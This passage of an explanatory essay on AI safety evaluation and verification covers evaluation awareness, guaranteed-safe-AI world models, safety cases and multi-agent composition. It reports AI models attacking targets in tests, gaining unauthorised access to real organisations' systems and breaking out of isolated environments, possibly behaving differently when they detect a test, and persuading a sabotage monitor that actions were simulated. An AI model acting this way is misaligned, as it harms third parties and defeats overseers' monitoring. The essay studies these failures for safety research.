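| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

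GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's reasoning suggests that it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. A test that recorded only deliveries would miss this. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, because many transcripts contained a mixture of them.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, which could mean that they are better aligned. But their reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. This evaluation awareness means that their behaviour may have depended on signs of a test. Better alignment and better detection of tests both predict fewer attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic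 and UK AISI disagree about the explanation.

An obvious check is to look only at runs in which the model's reasoning doesn't mention an alignment test. This would help, but silence is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, compared with the 2% of runs in which it had brought this up itself. (The question may have prompted some of those guesses.)

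Suspicion that a test is simulated can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. An attack may be less serious if no real person can be harmed, so the model's 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. In July, Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated when it was a real person, and OpenAI found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

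A newer model isn't necessarily more aware that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In later tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. UK AISI also notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, in which case even a perfectly realistic test could miss it.

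### Evidence that does not depend on fooling the model

A proof about every input in a domain holds even if the model recognises a test, because a given prompt has the same response distribution whether a tester or a customer sends it. If a verifier proves that an agent never requests an unconfirmed payment after any prompt in a set, this rules out any policy that would do so for some of those prompts. BEAVER's bounds are valid for the same reason, but each applies to only one exact prompt. Covering the prompts people will actually send, with all their signs of real use, remains an unsolved problem for large models.

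Internal evidence could also separate policies that look the same from outside, which is why Santos-Grueiro recommends it. The Llama model must contain some mechanism that changes the label in response to the evaluation notice. A researcher who found this mechanism could predict the switch without seeing the model in use.

A researcher who finds a difference between two models' activations still has to connect it to behaviour outside the test, because two harmless models that started training from different random weights also differ internally. One way would be to suppress whatever represents "this is a test" and check whether the model still behaves well. A mechanism that becomes active only in real use might leave no trace in activations recorded during tests. It would still be in the weights, but the work on small networks showed that reading such mechanisms from the weights is very hard.

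A model's written reasoning is much easier to read, and the UK replays relied on it heavily. But the reasoning comes from the model under test, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge they have no clear way to verify it. BEAVER's results for reasoning models also included many insecure answers that followed a safe-looking draft.

A model's aims hardly matter for some uses. Suppose a company uses a model to sort invoices into 20 categories, and its software accepts only a category name from the model. The company needs to know how often the model is wrong and whether someone could profit from the errors. The model has no internet access, so the company doesn't need to know what it would do online.

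The same reasoning applies to evaluations, where the model's aims are in doubt. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests before the July incident but no longer is.

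## Guarantees about effects in the world, tested against incidents

A command that deletes a folder is harmless in a throwaway test environment but could be disastrous on a hospital's server. An oracle that checks only the text must return the same verdict in both cases. It can detect a listed email address, but it can't verify that a reply "causes no harm", because that depends on what happens after the model has replied.

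*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about outcomes. To check an outcome, a verifier needs a world model, which is a formal description of the environment that predicts the effects of the system's actions. Harmful advice is a hard case because whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

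### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for several research programmes that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose an agent controls a refrigerator of vaccines, which must stay at or below 8 °C.

- **World model.** When the compressor is off, the temperature rises by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees per minute.
- **Safety specification.** The temperature never exceeds 8 °C.
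- **Verifier.** A program works out the worst case for each action the agent proposes, and blocks the action if the worst case violates the specification.

The refrigerator is at 5 °C, and the agent proposes to save electricity by switching the compressor off for nine minutes. At the worst-case warming rate of 0.3 degrees per minute, the temperature would reach $5 + 9 \times 0.3 = 7.7$ degrees, so the verifier allows it. It would reject twelve minutes, because the worst case is 8.6 degrees, even though the temperature would reach only 7.4 at a typical rate of 0.2 degrees per minute. This works without anyone having to understand the agent, as long as all its actions go through the verifier.

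More generally, let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of world models that the developers consider possible. An action $a$ is acceptable if

$$\max_{W \in \mathcal{W}} P_W(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \delta.$$

In the refrigerator example, $\delta$ is zero. For most real systems it has to be higher. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable level of risk, ideally through public deliberation.

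They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the steps.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have audited | A specification that holds in every possible world, so that no model is needed |
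| Safety specification | None | A logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated searches for failures | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on eleven levels and requires one of the top three for a strong guarantee. BEAVER would rank high on this scale because it gives a sound bound on a probability. But it has no world model, so the bound applies only to the language model's output, not to the effects of that output in the world.

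An imperfect world model can still support a guarantee if there is a known upper bound on its error rate. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, that lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising a system for a limited period and then verifying it again, which keeps $n$ small. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to come from evidence about the world, because the proof depends on it but doesn't establish it.

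Their proposed applications range from translating C programs into Rust to stabilising the climate. For the translation, the world model only has to specify which inputs the program accepts and what an attacker can do. Progress on such tasks has been quick. The paper predicted that AI could do much of the work of writing proofs, as Claude has since done for 123 software libraries. A proof about the climate would need a model of the climate, which is much harder to build.

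### How much of the world a proof needs

Another proposed application is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and accepts only those whose risk of harmful use is provably below a set limit. Its world model would have to describe how molecular structure causes disease. In 2022, a leading simulation covered about 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated ones. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the science this would require "wildly past the state of the art". Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone don't supply.

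One reply is that the world model doesn't have to be precise. The refrigerator's range of 0.1 to 0.3 degrees is a conservative over-approximation: it includes everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't. Similarly, a screening system could refuse every sequence it can't show to be harmless, without predicting how ill anyone would get. It would reject some useful medicines. It would also be sound only if its designers had thought of every biological mechanism by which a sequence can do harm, and nobody can be sure of having done that.

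A narrower specification, which lets a synthesis machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, avoids most of this. The proof would then cover the machine's software and its protection against tampering, without anyone having to simulate a body. The board could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, and the machine would make it without violating the specification. This seems to me the most practical form of the proposal, and it closely resembles the payment gate.

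People are harder to model than machines. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. That works well for a lift, where the designers can assume that anyone may press any button at any time. A chatbot's designers will be able to certify hardly any advice if they assume that readers may do anything at all with it, but a certificate that assumes sensible readers won't cover readers who act otherwise.

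Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I don't think this follows. An attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every possible attack, so a model good enough for planning an attack may be far too limited for ruling attacks out. The AI system's own model might also be impossible for people to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues give a better answer when they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written world model lets a regulator see and dispute those assumptions.

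Those assumptions can also become false over time. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, after which other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The test result was correct, but for traffic conditions that have since changed. Großmann makes the same point about guaranteed safe AI as a whole, noting that its guarantees depend on a sufficiently accurate world model, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

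### When the environment was not isolated

Many security tests of AI models assume that nothing the model does can reach anybody outside the test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which this was false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. In each, a Claude model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional organisation's computers, and was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access because of a misconfiguration, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, knew about. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

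In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Suppose a verifier had certified these tests beforehand. An obvious statement to prove would have been

$$\text{the environment is isolated} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no outside system is affected}.$$

The proof is easy and requires no knowledge of the model, because no output can reach anybody without a connection. The statement stayed true throughout the incidents, since an implication is true whenever its condition is false. But once the environment was online, the certificate guaranteed nothing about what the model might do to other people's computers.

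Probabilities show where the risk was:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{not isolated}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{isolated}).$$

A proof can reduce the last term to zero. The remaining risk then depends on network settings, which the proof assumes are correct. Thousands of earlier runs without an incident would be weak evidence about those settings, because runs on the same machines are not independent samples. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same partner.

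The developer can instead check the assumption. For example, a program could try to contact an outside address before each test and cancel the test if it gets a reply. Anthropic says measures such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that any guaranteed safe system have a monitor and a trusted backup, as Zheng and colleagues propose for vehicles. The system would switch to the backup when events contradict the world model.

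If someone leaves the vaccine refrigerator open and the temperature rises by one degree in the first minute, the monitor can turn the compressor back on. This works because the error shows up before it does much damage, but some errors become visible only through the harm they cause.

Checking isolation only at the start of a test isn't always enough. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The isolation failed because of what the models did, so a world model that treated it as fixed would have left out the most important possibility, that the models could break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the internet access in the UK AI Security Institute's test was deliberate, so a certificate that assumed isolation would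 never have applied to it.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September it had found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the environment was real, and a reckless willingness to keep going. In reruns, clearer signs that the systems were real did little to change Mythos 5's actions, much as in the UK institute's replays. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

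Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built such a test afterwards, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they had stated that the environment was fake. Because the environment was fake, Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real situations.

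### Layers that fail together

Developers often use several layers of protection so that a failure in one need not cause harm. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 and a monitor misses one such run in 100, harm gets through in one run out of 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues give a calculation of this type and state that the failures must be independent, meaning that the monitor's misses must be unrelated to the reasons for the model's misbehaviour.

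Anthropic in effect tested this when it ran one of its monitors, a language model designed mainly to detect sabotage, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left just the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

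The figure of one in 100,000 is meaningless when a mistake passes so easily from the model to its monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every violation that comes with a persuasive justification, and the rate of harm stays close to one in 1,000. Anthropic found that newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did reliably catch the behaviour. The security classifiers on its public models would also have stopped the three incidents it examined in depth, but the tests were run without them in order to measure what the models could do.

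### What current safety cases rely on

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may or may not include proofs. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed research priorities. It defines verification broadly enough to include qualitative justifications, treats it as an area for further research, and says that the science of building trustworthy AI does not yet cover all the risks.

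Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, including Mythos 5, is low. Most of the argument's eight main claims are about likelihood. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the second claim, Anthropic draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It does not cite formal verification of the models' behaviour as evidence for this claim. Anthropic also lists a limitation of its overall case, which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

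METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

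The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument from limited capabilities must be made again for each stronger model and may soon stop working. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, drew on much more non-public information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

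Proofs could strengthen parts of such a case. A developer could prove, for example, that the software that blocks dangerous actions always runs before an action is executed. The claim that nobody has overlooked a severe misalignment is much further from what a verifier can check, and the reviewers' doubts were largely about that claim.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Suppose two purchasing agents share an account of 10,000 euros, and somebody has proved that neither will ever spend more than 6,000. Even if both proofs are correct, the agents can together overdraw the account by 2,000 euros. Lowering each limit to 5,000 prevents this. Verification engineers routinely derive properties of a whole system this way, from guarantees about its parts and how they interact. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the method for AI, although they note that some AI components have no formal specification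 to start from.

Großmann argues that alignment, too, does not generally carry over from parts to wholes. In one study Großmann cites, groups of agents built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered their collective decisions, even though the models and prompts were the same.

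As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. They are therefore better evidence that tests of single agents miss important problems than that perfectly aligned agents would fail as a group. Even without these studies, it is clear that agents can each pass a check and still break a rule together. For example, one agent could reveal the first half of a private email address and another the second half, and a filter that searches each reply separately would pass both.

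Whether a guarantee carries over depends on the property and on where the check takes place. If every agent's payments go through one gate that requires the user's confirmation, the confirmation rule holds for 1,000 agents as well as for one. Effects on society usually have no such gate, and the system may change the facts that its world model relies on.

Großmann's example is software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. More police in an area observe more crime there, so the software sends even more police. A study of such systems found that this loop can run out of control even when the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever police are present. Each decision might still comply with a rule to patrol the areas with the most recorded crime. To detect the problem, a verifier would need a world model that includes how patrols affect the records.
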